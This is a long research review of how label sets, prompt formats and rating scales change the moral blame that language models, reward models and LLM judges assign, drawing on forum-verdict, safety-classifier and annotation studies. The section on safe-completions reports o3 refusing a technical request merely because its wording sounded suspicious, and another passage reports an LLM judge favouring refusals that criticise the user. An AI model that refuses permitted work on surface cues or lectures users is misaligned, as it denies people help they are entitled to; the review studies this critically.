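In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a model that learns the cut points between preference grades. Their data come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which grade each comparison between two replies on seven levels from −3 to 3. The model scores both replies and compares the difference with the cut points. A difference near zero falls in the band for "about equal", a larger one in the band for "slightly better", and so on. Training adjusts the scores and the cut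 points together, so the way annotators used the labels determines how wide each band is.

Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, a reward model trained the ordinary way ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, while one trained on all seven levels ranked 282 wrongly. When the first model was wrong, the losing reply's score was too high by 3.8 points on average, compared with 0.5 for the second. The drop in errors is the more reliable finding because the two training methods can produce scores on different scales, so some of the difference in points may come from the second model's scores being smaller overall.

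The advantage over hand-set weights is less consistent. The team tested six combinations of three starting models and two datasets, and its preferred method had the highest average on RewardBench in three of them.

More categories can therefore improve a reward model's rankings, depending on the model and the data. Like the simpler preference schemas, the seven levels do not record moral verdicts.

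### Confident rankings where people disagree

Tie and strength labels record one annotator's view. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied what reward models learn when several annotators disagree. They used two datasets with at least three annotators per pair. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, excluding disagreements in which every annotator's preference was slight.

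Most disagreements were about taste, such as length or format, but some were moral. In one case, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply said there were none, and the other offered some. The annotators disagreed on which was better.

The team trained some reward models on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every annotator's separate answer. In the first dataset, models trained on the majority's choice gave the winning reply a 79% chance of being preferred on pairs where the annotators agreed. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, they still gave one reply a 66% chance. Training on every answer lowered these figures to 67% and 58%.

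Training on every answer made the models less confident about all pairs but did not help them identify the disputed ones. The team checked whether the gap between two replies' scores was smaller when annotators disagreed. Every ordinary reward model, including two much larger existing ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on this test, where guessing scores 0.5. Cheng and colleagues' argument for keeping individual labels concerned overall calibration, and these results suggest that a model can become less overconfident on average without its confidence dropping more on disputed pairs.

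One cause may be that an ordinary reward model gives each reply a single score. Zhang and colleagues also trained models that predict a spread of opinions, either as a mean and a variance or as the chance of each rating from 1 to 5. With their preferred training method, these models scored between 0.58 and 0.65, which is a modest improvement, but a developer who used them to find disputed moral cases would still miss many. The mean-and-variance models predicted individual annotators' choices about as accurately as ordinary ones did.

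The team then tested language models as judges, a common substitute for human annotators. In the first dataset, the judge picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed and 73.8% of those on which they disagreed. In some of the disputed pairs, both replies refused the user's request. When only one refusal criticised the request or the user's values, the judge preferred that one 65% of the time and the other 25%.

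If a developer used such a judge to supply training preferences, the chatbot might learn to criticise users in cases where people disagree about which reply is better. However, critical refusals may be longer or more detailed than plain ones, so the judge may have favoured length or detail rather than criticism.

### From two kinds of reply to three

Chatbot developers have also changed the categories that govern a model's behaviour. OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain why the company stopped. They asked its o3 model twice for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording sounded more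 suspicious.

The new training has three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that gives only general information, and a refusal that offers a reason and alternatives. During the later stage of training, each reply receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = h × s.

Suppose a full answer is perfectly helpful but fairly unsafe, with h = 1 and s = 0.3. Its reward is 0.3. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer with h = 0.7 and s = 1 earns 0.7, so the model learns to prefer it. This middle reply was not among the choices under the old training.

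The team compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% of the old model's. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%. The share of clearly unsafe replies fell by a third. GPT-5, which had the new training, did better than o3 by similar margins, but those two models also differ in many other ways.

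In automatic grading, the new model gained more than one point out of four for helpfulness on malicious requests. The grading rules partly guarantee that result, because they give a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with concrete alternatives up to 3. The human comparisons did not use those rules, so they are better evidence.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the results can't be attributed to the third category alone. It also made the reward graded and began judging the harm a reply could do instead of the user's request. That last change matters most for blame. A model that must comply or refuse according to intent has to decide whether the user means harm, while a model that assesses the harm its own reply could do can often leave that question open. Yuan and colleagues still have the second model refuse anyone who states a harmful aim. They did not count how often either model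 accused users of bad intentions, which would have been the most useful figure here.

Others besides OpenAI have made this change. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

### From flagged messages to blamed people

The effect on thresholds should carry over from safety to blame, because it comes from the arithmetic of training, not the meaning of the labels. If a builder relabels "slightly wrong" cases as "wrong", a model trained on those labels should find more people in the wrong, just as the defensive version of Llama Guard was stricter than the permissive one. The size of the change will depend on how many cases are borderline and how strongly people disagree about them.

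The effect may be larger when a label concerns a person. Qwen3Guard classifies both users' requests and chatbots' replies, and a verdict on a request is closer to a judgment of somebody's conduct. Switching between strict and loose mode changed the 8B model's score by up to 15.4 points on English requests, but by no more than 6.3 points on replies. The Qwen Team suggests that some test builders let borderline requests through and rely on the chatbot to answer them safely, while others want to block the requests themselves. That is a disagreement about how suspicious to be of what a person says, and people who judge moral stories disagree in similar ways.

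But "strict" means different things in content moderation and moral judgment. A company that blocks doubtful content can call this caution, since it most fears letting something harmful through. Someone who finds the narrator at fault in every doubtful story is being careless with other people's reputations. The safety-work default of counting ambiguous cases as bad would therefore be hard to defend in a moral dataset.

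The forum's no-fault verdict also differs in kind from "controversial". Safe, controversial and unsafe form a scale, so a builder who removes the middle category can move its cases to either end. "No one at fault" isn't a midpoint between "author at fault" and "other at fault", because choosing either of those means blaming someone, so neither a strict nor a loose mapping can preserve what the commenters meant. In Scruples, turning "no one at fault" into "other at fault" would raise the share of judgments against the other party from 59.2% to 68.1% and leave the share against the narrator unchanged.

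None of the studies in this section trained a model with and without a no-fault category. Scruples would allow this comparison, since Lourie and colleagues published the votes for every story. A researcher could train one model on all five verdicts, a second with the no-fault stories removed, and a third with those stories relabelled "other at fault", then ask each model about the narrator and the other party separately. If the two altered models blamed more people but still ranked the stories in the same order of seriousness, as the two versions of Llama Guard seem to have done, a new threshold could undo most of the harm. If the order also changed, the missing category would have affected what the models learned about fault, and adjusting the threshold would not be enough.

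## Experiments that change the answers offered to a finished model

Experiments on finished models keep the training fixed and change only how researchers ask for a judgment. In the one most relevant to blame, van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare forum verdicts with free replies.

### Four ways of asking about the same story

Researchers collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole dated between January and March 2025 and gave them to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. To compare formats, they drew a sample of 100 original posts and 1,100 lightly rewritten ones.

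The main format listed the five forum verdicts with their definitions and asked for a verdict followed by a one-paragraph explanation. A second format asked for the explanation first. A third moved the instructions into the system message, where a developer sets a model's task before the user writes anything. The fourth gave the model only the story, and a classifier model then sorted the free replies.

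The models found the narrator solely at fault in 38.2% of cases in the main format and in 9.2% when they received only the story. The classifier found no verdict in 21.0% of the free replies to original posts, compared with at most 2.0% of the replies in the second and third formats.

The next table shows how often each model's verdict on the original posts differed from its verdict in the main format. The first column shows how often three runs in the main format disagreed, which indicates how much of the change could be due to chance.

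| Model | Main format repeated | Explanation first | Instructions in system message | Story alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when asked again in the same way, yet it changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved to the system message. The paper calls the two sets of instructions identical, but its appendix shows that the system message used shorter definitions. For example, the definition of "No one at fault" omitted the remark "Shit happens". The difference in wording may therefore explain some of the changed verdicts.

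When asked for the explanation first, the models blamed only one side in 67.2% of cases, compared with 71.0% in the main format. The paper also reports that verdicts of "everyone at fault" and "no one at fault" together rose from 15.2% to 20.5%. These figures are inconsistent, because if 71.0% of verdicts in the main format blamed one side, nearly 29% should have blamed both or neither, not 15.2%. Both comparisons imply that such verdicts increased by four or five percentage points, so the direction is probably right. But the combined figure includes both verdicts that blame everyone and verdicts that blame no one, so the increase doesn't show that explaining first made the models more lenient.

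The shift may occur because a model writes its answer in order, so a model that gives its verdict first does so before writing anything about the other person's side. If so, models that reason at length before answering should depend less on the format, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva found them only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three formats with labels 69.2% of the time with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so 61.3% of the time, and its ordinary counterpart 58.6%.

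### How far to trust the fourfold drop

The 38.2% and 9.2% come from a sample that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva balanced so that GPT-4.1, in the main format, had given each of the four main verdicts to 300 texts. In the full collection, 55.6% of the models' verdicts blamed only the other party. The sample therefore contains unusually many stories in which a model had blamed the narrator, and the two percentages are not rates for ordinary forum posts.

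This selection could also exaggerate the drop. Some of the chosen stories were borderline cases that GPT-4.1 happened to judge harshly in the main format, and it would probably judge some of them less harshly in any other. The paper's counts allow a rough check. In the two alternative formats that kept the labels, changes from blaming the narrator to clearing her exceeded changes in the other direction by about 7% of all judgments. When the model was given only the story, the difference was about 14%, even without counting replies that gave no verdict. Selection may explain much of the 7% difference, but it is less likely to explain why the difference was twice as large with the story alone.

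The classifier is another source of error. The paper identifies it as Gemini in the tables but as GPT-4.1-mini in the methods section and an appendix. Two people who sorted a sample of 100 free replies agreed moderately on the five verdicts (a kappa of 0.57) and better on whether the reply blamed the narrator (0.76). In the appendix, which uses the 59 replies left after removing duplicates, the classifier's agreement with the two people was 0.36 and 0.47 on the five verdicts, but between 0.79 and 0.90 on whether the reply blamed the narrator.

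The classifier also found no verdict in 40% of these replies, while the two people found none in 15% to 19%. If it overcounted by the same factor across all free replies, the true share without a verdict would be 8% to 10%, not 21.0%. This estimate is rough because the sample deliberately included many ambiguous replies.

The drop in blame is less vulnerable to this error. If every reply in the "no verdict" group had actually found the narrator solely at fault, the share of such verdicts would be about 30%, still below 38.2%.

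The cause of the drop is less clear, because the story-only format removed the instruction to judge, the model's assigned role as a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas, and the one-paragraph limit along with the verdicts and their definitions. A forum post usually still includes the narrator's question about whether she was wrong, but a model can respond to it as a friend would, with sympathy and advice.

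### A milder judgment or an unstated one

According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, the free replies were mostly supportive and practical. Suppose the sister who refused to buy the contraceptive receives this reply: "You wanted her to face her fear, which is understandable. It might help to tell her you're sorry about the timing." The model may have judged her blameless, or judged her at fault without saying so.

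The classifier's instructions make such replies hard to interpret. Under the instructions for posts in the forum's style, a reply that took the narrator's side counted as clearing her. Under those for posts rewritten in other styles, the classifier had to give judgments of actions priority over acknowledgement of feelings. Without that second instruction, it could count a reply that only expressed sympathy as clearing the narrator.

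The share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell by 29 points. If the figures are taken at face value, replies without a verdict account for at most 21 of those points, so at least eight must come from replies that the classifier read as giving a different verdict. In about 16% of all judgments, a model blamed the narrator in the main format and cleared her in its free reply.

Still, a model's reply can omit the last step of a judgment. In Hosseini and colleagues' medical cases, models rated patients as responsible for their habits but tended not to say that losing a kidney was the patients' own fault. A researcher could test for unstated blame in the forum stories by following each free reply with the question "Did she do anything wrong?" If the model then criticised the narrator, its first reply had left something out. A second reply that cleared her would be less informative, because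 the model might only be staying consistent with its first.

### When the labels go but the question stays

Other experiments removed the list of answers but still told the model to take a position. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) used a political questionnaire with 62 statements and four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

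Ten models first received the four answers without being required to choose one. Even the most compliant model failed to give a usable answer to about a quarter of the statements, and three of the four GPT versions never gave one. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only six were refusals. Instructions such as "You have to pick one of the four options" made some models comply, but the two GPT-4 versions still mostly didn't. A forced answer from these models is therefore poor evidence that they favoured one side.

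Röttger and colleagues then asked two of the models to write about each statement, for example in a blog post, and to agree or disagree clearly. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither switched in the other direction on any statement. The classifier matched human labels at least 99% of the time and the models still had to take a side, so classification errors and failures to take a side can't explain the result. But writing a blog post is a different task from answering a questionnaire, so the missing answer options may not have caused the switches.

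Question wording affected answers even when the options stayed the same. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view".

Those models all date from 2023. Later ones seem more likely to make a clear choice when a question calls for one. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas, such as whether to harm one person to save others. In one format, the models had to say in their own words what they would do. Two other models read the replies, and both found a clear decision in 97.5% of them. These decisions largely matched the tested models' numerical ratings of the same actions.

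Models also differ in how often they avoid a decision, and the rate for a single model can vary by case. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, a user asked for advice on whether to divert a runaway trolley. GPT-4o avoided giving a clear yes or no in 26.1% of replies, while o1-mini, a reasoning model, did so in 0.7%. But when asked whether to push a man off a footbridge, o1-mini refused to answer 33.1% of the time.

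The most recent comparison, *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026), is also closer to blame, because it asked models whether what a person did was wrong. It gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, up to 105 short stories in six languages, and varied whether they answered in a free sentence or chose a letter that stood for a full statement. For a typical model and language, the two formats' scores had a correlation of 0.92 across stories, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

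A high correlation means that the models ranked the stories in much the same way. It would be just as high if answering in free sentences lowered every story's score by ten points, so the rate of blame may still have changed. Huang and colleagues also left out replies that took both sides or no position, the replies that matter most for the question of unstated judgment.

But their results give no sign that free answers are milder in general, and a free answer can evidently express a firm judgment when the question requires one. A model's clear free answers about a story were unanimous, either all for "wrong" or all against it, in 81% of cases, compared with only 49% for lettered statements.

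The missing instruction to judge therefore probably explains more of the fourfold drop than the missing labels do. This is an inference, because neither of the two 2026 studies of newer models used the forum's five verdicts or asked models to divide blame between two people. An experimenter could test it by adding a format to van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, with the question "Who, if anyone, was at fault?" and no list of answers. The further blame fell from about 38% toward 9%, the more the labels would matter.

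### "Yes", "no" and the word in the question

Rewording a yes-or-no question can change how often a model assigns blame, even when the available verdicts stay the same. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. Its second study, which included 490 people, reworded questions so that the same action required a "yes" in one version and a "no" in another. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so their decisions depended on the wording. People did not show this tendency. According to PsyPost, the models showed the same bias in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from r/AmItheAsshole. Those dilemmas were about what to do, such as whether to help a roommate, so they are indirect evidence about blame.

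A model that tends to answer "no" will seem lenient when asked "Was she wrong?" and harsh when asked "Was she right?" Huang and colleagues found this tendency for all eight models in all six languages, with an average size of 11 percentage points in each direction. A model that would otherwise call half of the acts in a dataset wrong would therefore call 39% wrong under the first question and 61% under the second.

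The lean reversed when the models chose between lettered statements. They then tended to choose the statement that repeated the word in the question, by an average of 8 points. So "Was it wrong?" made them more lenient when the options were yes and no, but harsher when the options were "A: it was wrong" and "B: it was right". Averaging over both wordings of the question can cancel either effect.

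Negative questions create a different problem, because a "yes" to "Wasn't what he did wrong?" might mean that it was wrong or that it wasn't. Huang and colleagues compared a fixed rule for reading the opening "yes" or "no" with another model's reading of the whole sentence. The two readings differed for 31.3% of replies to negative questions and 3.3% of replies to plain ones. Evaluators who record only the first word could report a change in blame when the model's judgment hasn't changed.

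Huang's earlier study separates several causes of what looks like a single bias towards "no". When the prompt listed "yes" first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning endorsed a course of action 91 percentage points less often if endorsing it meant answering "yes" than if it meant answering "no". The word itself accounted for 70 of those points and its position in the list for 21, though these estimates are less certain because some answers were unreadable.

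GPT-5.6 Luna, with its reasoning setting at "none", showed almost no bias on the same test. But when neutral letters replaced "yes" and "no", it tended strongly to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition, with a gap of 42 points. If this tendency carried over to blame, the model would find more people at fault when asked "Is she at fault?" than when asked "Is she blameless?", even with the letters and their order balanced.

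These effects were strongest in dilemmas where the model had rated the two courses of action about equally. The format hardly mattered when the model clearly favoured one, so a test made up of obvious wrongs could fail to reveal the bias.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral choices. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral preferences cannot be upheld.

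### Adding options to a dilemma

Most of these experiments keep the same possible judgments and change how a model expresses them. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead added two options to 307 dilemmas that originally had two. One was a compromise, and the other changed the terms of the conflict, for example by involving someone new.

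People chose one of the new options about 60% of the time. Fifteen models did so 41% of the time when people had written the new options, and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had written them. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not have caused the whole difference. But people chose the new options at almost the same rate in both sets, which makes it less likely that the dilemmas with GPT-5's options called for compromise more often.

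The options in this experiment are actions, not verdicts, and preferring a compromise doesn't clear anyone of blame. But the result suggests a problem for moral tests that include a no-fault option. A model may choose that option more often because of its phrasing, and a test that uses only one wording can't distinguish this effect from a judgment that nobody did wrong.

### Why "no one at fault" is a fragile verdict

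Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the stories. On the full collection of posts, they made three kinds of trivial edit, such as changing the time of day, and retold each story from two other points of view. They also added six kinds of persuasive remark, such as the narrator's claim that her friends agree with her. Overall, 12.4% of verdicts changed.

The paper breaks the changes down by the original verdict:

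| Original verdict | Share that changed |
|---|---|
| No one at fault | 54.0% |
| Everyone at fault | 50.6% |
| Author at fault | 29.8% |
| Other at fault | 8.9% |

These rates can't all be averages over the same changes that produced the 12.4%. "Other at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, so if those changed 8.9% of the time and all others at least 29.8% of the time, the overall rate would be at least 18%. Elsewhere the paper gives the rate for "no one at fault" as 30.2%, which is easier to reconcile with the total. Both passages describe "no one at fault" as the most fragile verdict, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

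One of the stories is about a man whose girlfriend gets anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asked him to make her a cup of tea, he asked whether she was sure. Three of the four models found no one at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four found him at fault. His conduct was the same in both versions, but a reader might reasonably take the new sentence as a sign that he hadn't considered her side.

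Models were also more likely to change their verdict on a story if they had given varying answers to the original version. They seem to use "no one at fault" mostly for close cases, where a small change can alter the verdict. When verdicts changed, they most often became "other at fault", so the newly blamed person often had not told their side.

Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the original question would change. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute this to the narrative perspective, but the retold stories also came with the slang-free definitions mentioned earlier and new label names such as "Main_At_Fault", so the experiment can't separate the effect of retelling the story from that of rewording the label set.

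### The same five verdicts in a debate

The rate at which models assign blame can change a great deal even when the labels in the prompt stay the same. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), three models judged 1,000 forum posts that commenters had disagreed about. Each model first judged the posts alone. Pairs of models then debated them for up to four rounds, using the same five verdicts.

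In one debate format, both models gave their first verdict before seeing the other's answer. The table shows how often each model blamed the narrator, counting both "author at fault" and "everyone at fault" verdicts. The debate column gives a range where that rate depended on the opponent.

| Model | Judging alone | First verdict in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 10–13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33% | 33–36% |
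| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% | 41% |

Gemini blamed the narrator much less often once its instructions described a debate, even before it had read anything from its opponent. Most of the change came from "everyone at fault", which fell from about 25% of its verdicts to 7%, while "other at fault" rose from about 27% to 51–52%. The other two models changed little. A prompt can therefore change one model's rate of blame by more than 20 points while barely changing another's, so a ranking of models by harshness may not hold for a different prompt.

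The order in which the models spoke also affected how often they agreed. When Claude and GPT-4.1 answered independently, they agreed immediately on 66.1% of posts. When they took turns and Claude went first, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, mainly because GPT-4.1 tended to adopt the verdict it had just read. When GPT-4.1 went first, they agreed only about 40% of the time. Yet when both answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 almost never gave up its first verdict. A company that has several models judge a complaint together could therefore get a different finding of fault by changing which one speaks first.

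Text unrelated to the case can shift a model's verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* kept the five forum verdicts and added short, irrelevant anecdotes, such as a description of a foul smell, to the instructions. Some verdicts' probabilities moved by as much as 28 points on average, though not in a consistent direction across models. A comparison of two label sets therefore needs a control that changes the prompt by a similar amount but keeps the labels the same. Without that control, a difference that seems to come from a missing no-fault option might have followed almost any change to the prompt.

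## Graded scales and labels that keep disagreement

Graded scales record how badly someone behaved, and soft labels record the share of people who gave each answer, both of which a single verdict leaves out. Most studies of these methods deal with toxicity, word meanings or images, so much of the evidence about blame is indirect.

### What a scale adds and where it fails

On a blame scale from 0 to 100, an annotator can give 15 to a sister who refused an errand and 80 to one who also mocked the person who asked. The label "author at fault" covers both. Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, point out that the steps between ordered labels such as "slightly" and "seriously" at fault may not be equal, and that two stories with the same label may still differ. A numeric scale with a true zero seems to solve both problems only if annotators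 use it in the same way, and Sakaguchi and Van Durme doubt that people have a well-calibrated scale in mind for an unfamiliar task.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, list common problems with rating scales. Annotators use the scale differently, so one may give a 7 and another an 8 for the same opinion. The same person may also rate the same item differently later. Many people favour one part of the scale, often the middle. A scale with few points can feel too restrictive, while one with many can overwhelm annotators and make them less consistent.

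One study measured how consistently people use a rating scale by having them rate 3,207 English words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). When people rated the same term twice, 37% of the second ratings differed from the first, by 1.27 points on average. The longer the gap between the two ratings, the more often they differed. If people are this inconsistent about single words, a difference of a few points between two blame ratings probably means little.

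In best-worst scaling, annotators compare items instead of rating them with numbers. An annotator sees four items and picks the highest and the lowest, for example the most and least blameworthy of four stories. If the annotator picks A as the most blameworthy and D as the least, these two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only B against C. An item's score is the percentage of times people chose it as the highest minus the percentage of times they chose it as the lowest.

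To compare reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly split each method's answers in half and compared how the two halves ranked the terms. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with only about 30% as many answers. Its advantage was much larger for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.17 for ratings. Moral stories are more complicated than any of these phrases, so the advantage might be large there too, but reading four stories at once is more work than reading four phrases.

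The method has a more basic drawback for blame, because it ranks conduct without showing where wrongdoing begins. Even if all four narrators are innocent, annotators must pick one as the most blameworthy, as with the parsley in the Scruples pairs. The refusal to buy the contraceptive could score near the bottom in a collection of assaults and near the top in a collection of minor household disputes. Sakaguchi and Van Durme offer a compromise in which annotators see five items together and rate each on a numerical scale. The scale keeps its zero, and seeing the items together helps annotators use it consistently. On several tasks, two annotations per item gave about the same quality as the usual three, which would let a dataset builder label 50% more items for the same money.

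### Correcting for strict and lenient annotators

The Measuring Hate Speech project at the University of California, Berkeley, keeps each annotator's ratings and estimates how harshly or leniently that annotator tends to rate. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) introduced the method. According to the catalogue entry *Measuring Hate Speech*, 7,912 annotators labelled 39,565 comments on ten graded questions, including how far a comment insults, humiliates or dehumanises a group and whether it attacks or defends that group. A statistical model combines the answers into one continuous score.

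*Rating the Raters* (2026) describes the parts of this model. It predicts whether an annotator will choose an answer, such as "strongly agree", over the one just below it, such as "agree":

log odds = comment's score − question's difficulty − annotator's severity − answer's threshold.

A question is difficult if few comments get a high answer on it, as with the question about calls for genocide. Here, a "severe" annotator needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful, and so is more lenient towards the speaker. Suppose a comment scores 1 and the difficulty and threshold are both 0. An annotator with a severity of −1 has log odds of 2 and picks the higher answer 88% of the time, while one with a severity of 1 picks it 50% of the time. Since each annotator rates many comments, the model can estimate these severities and adjust each comment's score for the annotators who rated it.

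The score described in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) runs from strong counter-speech at the negative end to genocidal hate speech at the positive end. Text defending a group therefore has its own range of scores, whereas most toxicity datasets merge it with neutral text. A blame scale built this way could run from admirable to terrible conduct, with blameless conduct somewhere in between.

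Severity closely resembles the evidence threshold for blame, so the method could show whether a group of annotators blames readily or reluctantly. But it gives each annotator only one severity score. If one person always thinks that family members owe each other help and another always puts independence first, they will rank stories differently, and adjusting their ratings up or down the scale can't reconcile those rankings. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* found a difference of this kind in the hate speech data: the wording associated with higher ratings differed between white annotators and annotators of colour. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) presents the same data as material for studying annotators' perspectives. If a dataset's builder publishes only the corrected score, its users can't see those perspectives.

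### Rating scales for model judges

Language models now do much of this rating, and two studies from 2026 tested whether the choice of scale affects their scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items from six tasks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They compared the average human and model scores using the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when the two sets of scores are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one group consistently scores higher.

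| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral scenarios | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| All six tasks together | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The moral task used scenarios from MoralChoice, such as one in which someone refuses to kill a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again. Raters scored the answer for moral soundness, coherent reasoning, agreement with shared values and depth, so a low score could mean that the answer was shallow. They did not rate how much anyone was to blame. The task had only 25 items. By a rough calculation, a figure of 0.891 from so few items is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.95, so the ranking of the three scales on moral questions is uncertain.

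Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten newer reasoning models as judges of the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each. They varied the model, the prompt length and the scale, and compared the results with people's ratings from 1 to 7. On average, a judge's scores were only 0.11 points too high or too low, but changing the scale alone moved a toxicity judge's average by up to 0.93 points.

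Models overrated toxicity mainly on a scale from −3 to 3, by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that models treat 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. A harmless sentence scored 0 then converts to 4 on the 1–7 scale, which makes it look moderately toxic. Blame ratings could have the same problem, since 0 is a natural score for someone who did nothing wrong. Longer prompts that explained the points on the scale reduced the error in toxicity ratings.

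Li and colleagues found the best agreement on a 0–5 scale, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff found smaller errors on 0–1 and 0–100 than on the two seven-point scales. These results seem to conflict over fine scales, but the two studies treated fractions differently. Li and colleagues allowed them on every scale, so a judge could answer 3.75 out of 5, which can be as precise as 75 out of 100. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's examples showed only whole numbers on the seven-point scales.

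Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that most models tended to rate both sentiment and toxicity too high, or both too low. A researcher could correct for this much as they would for an annotator's severity. In a separate test, judges decided whether answers to hard questions were correct. More detailed prompts hardly changed their accuracy, but the share of their errors in which they accepted a wrong answer fell from 81% to 52%. Two judges of blame could likewise be equally accurate even if one errs mostly by blaming innocent people and the other by clearing guilty ones.

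### "Responsible" and "at fault" on a scale

The wording of a rated question can matter more than the number of points on its scale. The clearest example is the study of kidney patients by Hosseini and colleagues, published in August 2026. It tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families (including one from Google's related Gemma line). One set of stories used a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 5 ("definitely yes"), and the other used one from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

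| Question about the patient | Scale | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the habit? | 1–5 | 4.43 | 4.42 |
| Responsible for the organ failure? | 1–5 | 3.76 | 3.94 |
| Responsible for not getting the kidney? | 1–5 | 3.37 | 3.56 |
| Responsible for the habit? | 1–7 | 5.38 | 5.95 |
| Responsible for the organ failure? | 1–7 | 3.89 | 5.17 |
| Own fault for not getting the kidney? | 1–7 | 2.90 | 4.84 |

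The average model somewhat disagreed with the statement about fault, while the average person somewhat agreed. A dataset builder who split the scale at "neutral" would record opposite verdicts for the two.

Some of that gap arises because the models gave lower ratings to patients who could not have known the risk, and only the seven-point set included such patients. In the stories where the patient did know, the models' average responsibility ratings were 6.38 for the habit and 5.07 for the organ failure, and their average fault rating was 3.82. People's ratings barely depended on what the patient knew, so their overall averages can fairly be compared with these figures. The models matched or exceeded people on responsibility but were still about a point lower on fault.

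The word "fault" may not explain the rest either. In the question, a doctor had passed over the patient because of the habit, a choice the models rated as unfair (5.61, against 3.90 for people). Someone who thinks the choice was unfair has a reason to deny that the loss was the patient's own fault. To isolate the effect of the word, an experimenter would have to ask about both "responsibility" and "fault" for the lost kidney in the same stories.

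### What an average of 50 hides

Suppose 100 people rate how much the sister who refused is at fault, and the average is 50. Everyone may have given her a 50, or half may have given her 0 and half 100. A model trained on the average learns to call her moderately at fault in both cases, although nobody in the divided group thinks so. This is a strong reason to publish the full distribution of ratings instead of only the average, since the distribution has one peak in the first case and two in the second.

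A distribution still can't separate moderate blame from doubt, so annotators need another way to say they are unsure. Seeing the distribution's shape also requires many annotators. Stories in Scruples have a median of eight votes. If a community is evenly divided, eight of its members chosen at random will split 6 to 2 or more lopsidedly 29% of the time.

Asking one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking many people, because it gives little information about how much people disagree. Hosseini and colleagues ran each model ten times per condition, and on the fault question the median model gave its most common rating 73% of the time.

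### Telling a divided community from an unsure model

Soft labels apply the same idea to verdicts. But a model's prediction of 50% could mean either that the community is divided or that the model is unsure. Lourie and colleagues changed the last step of their Scruples models to distinguish these cases.

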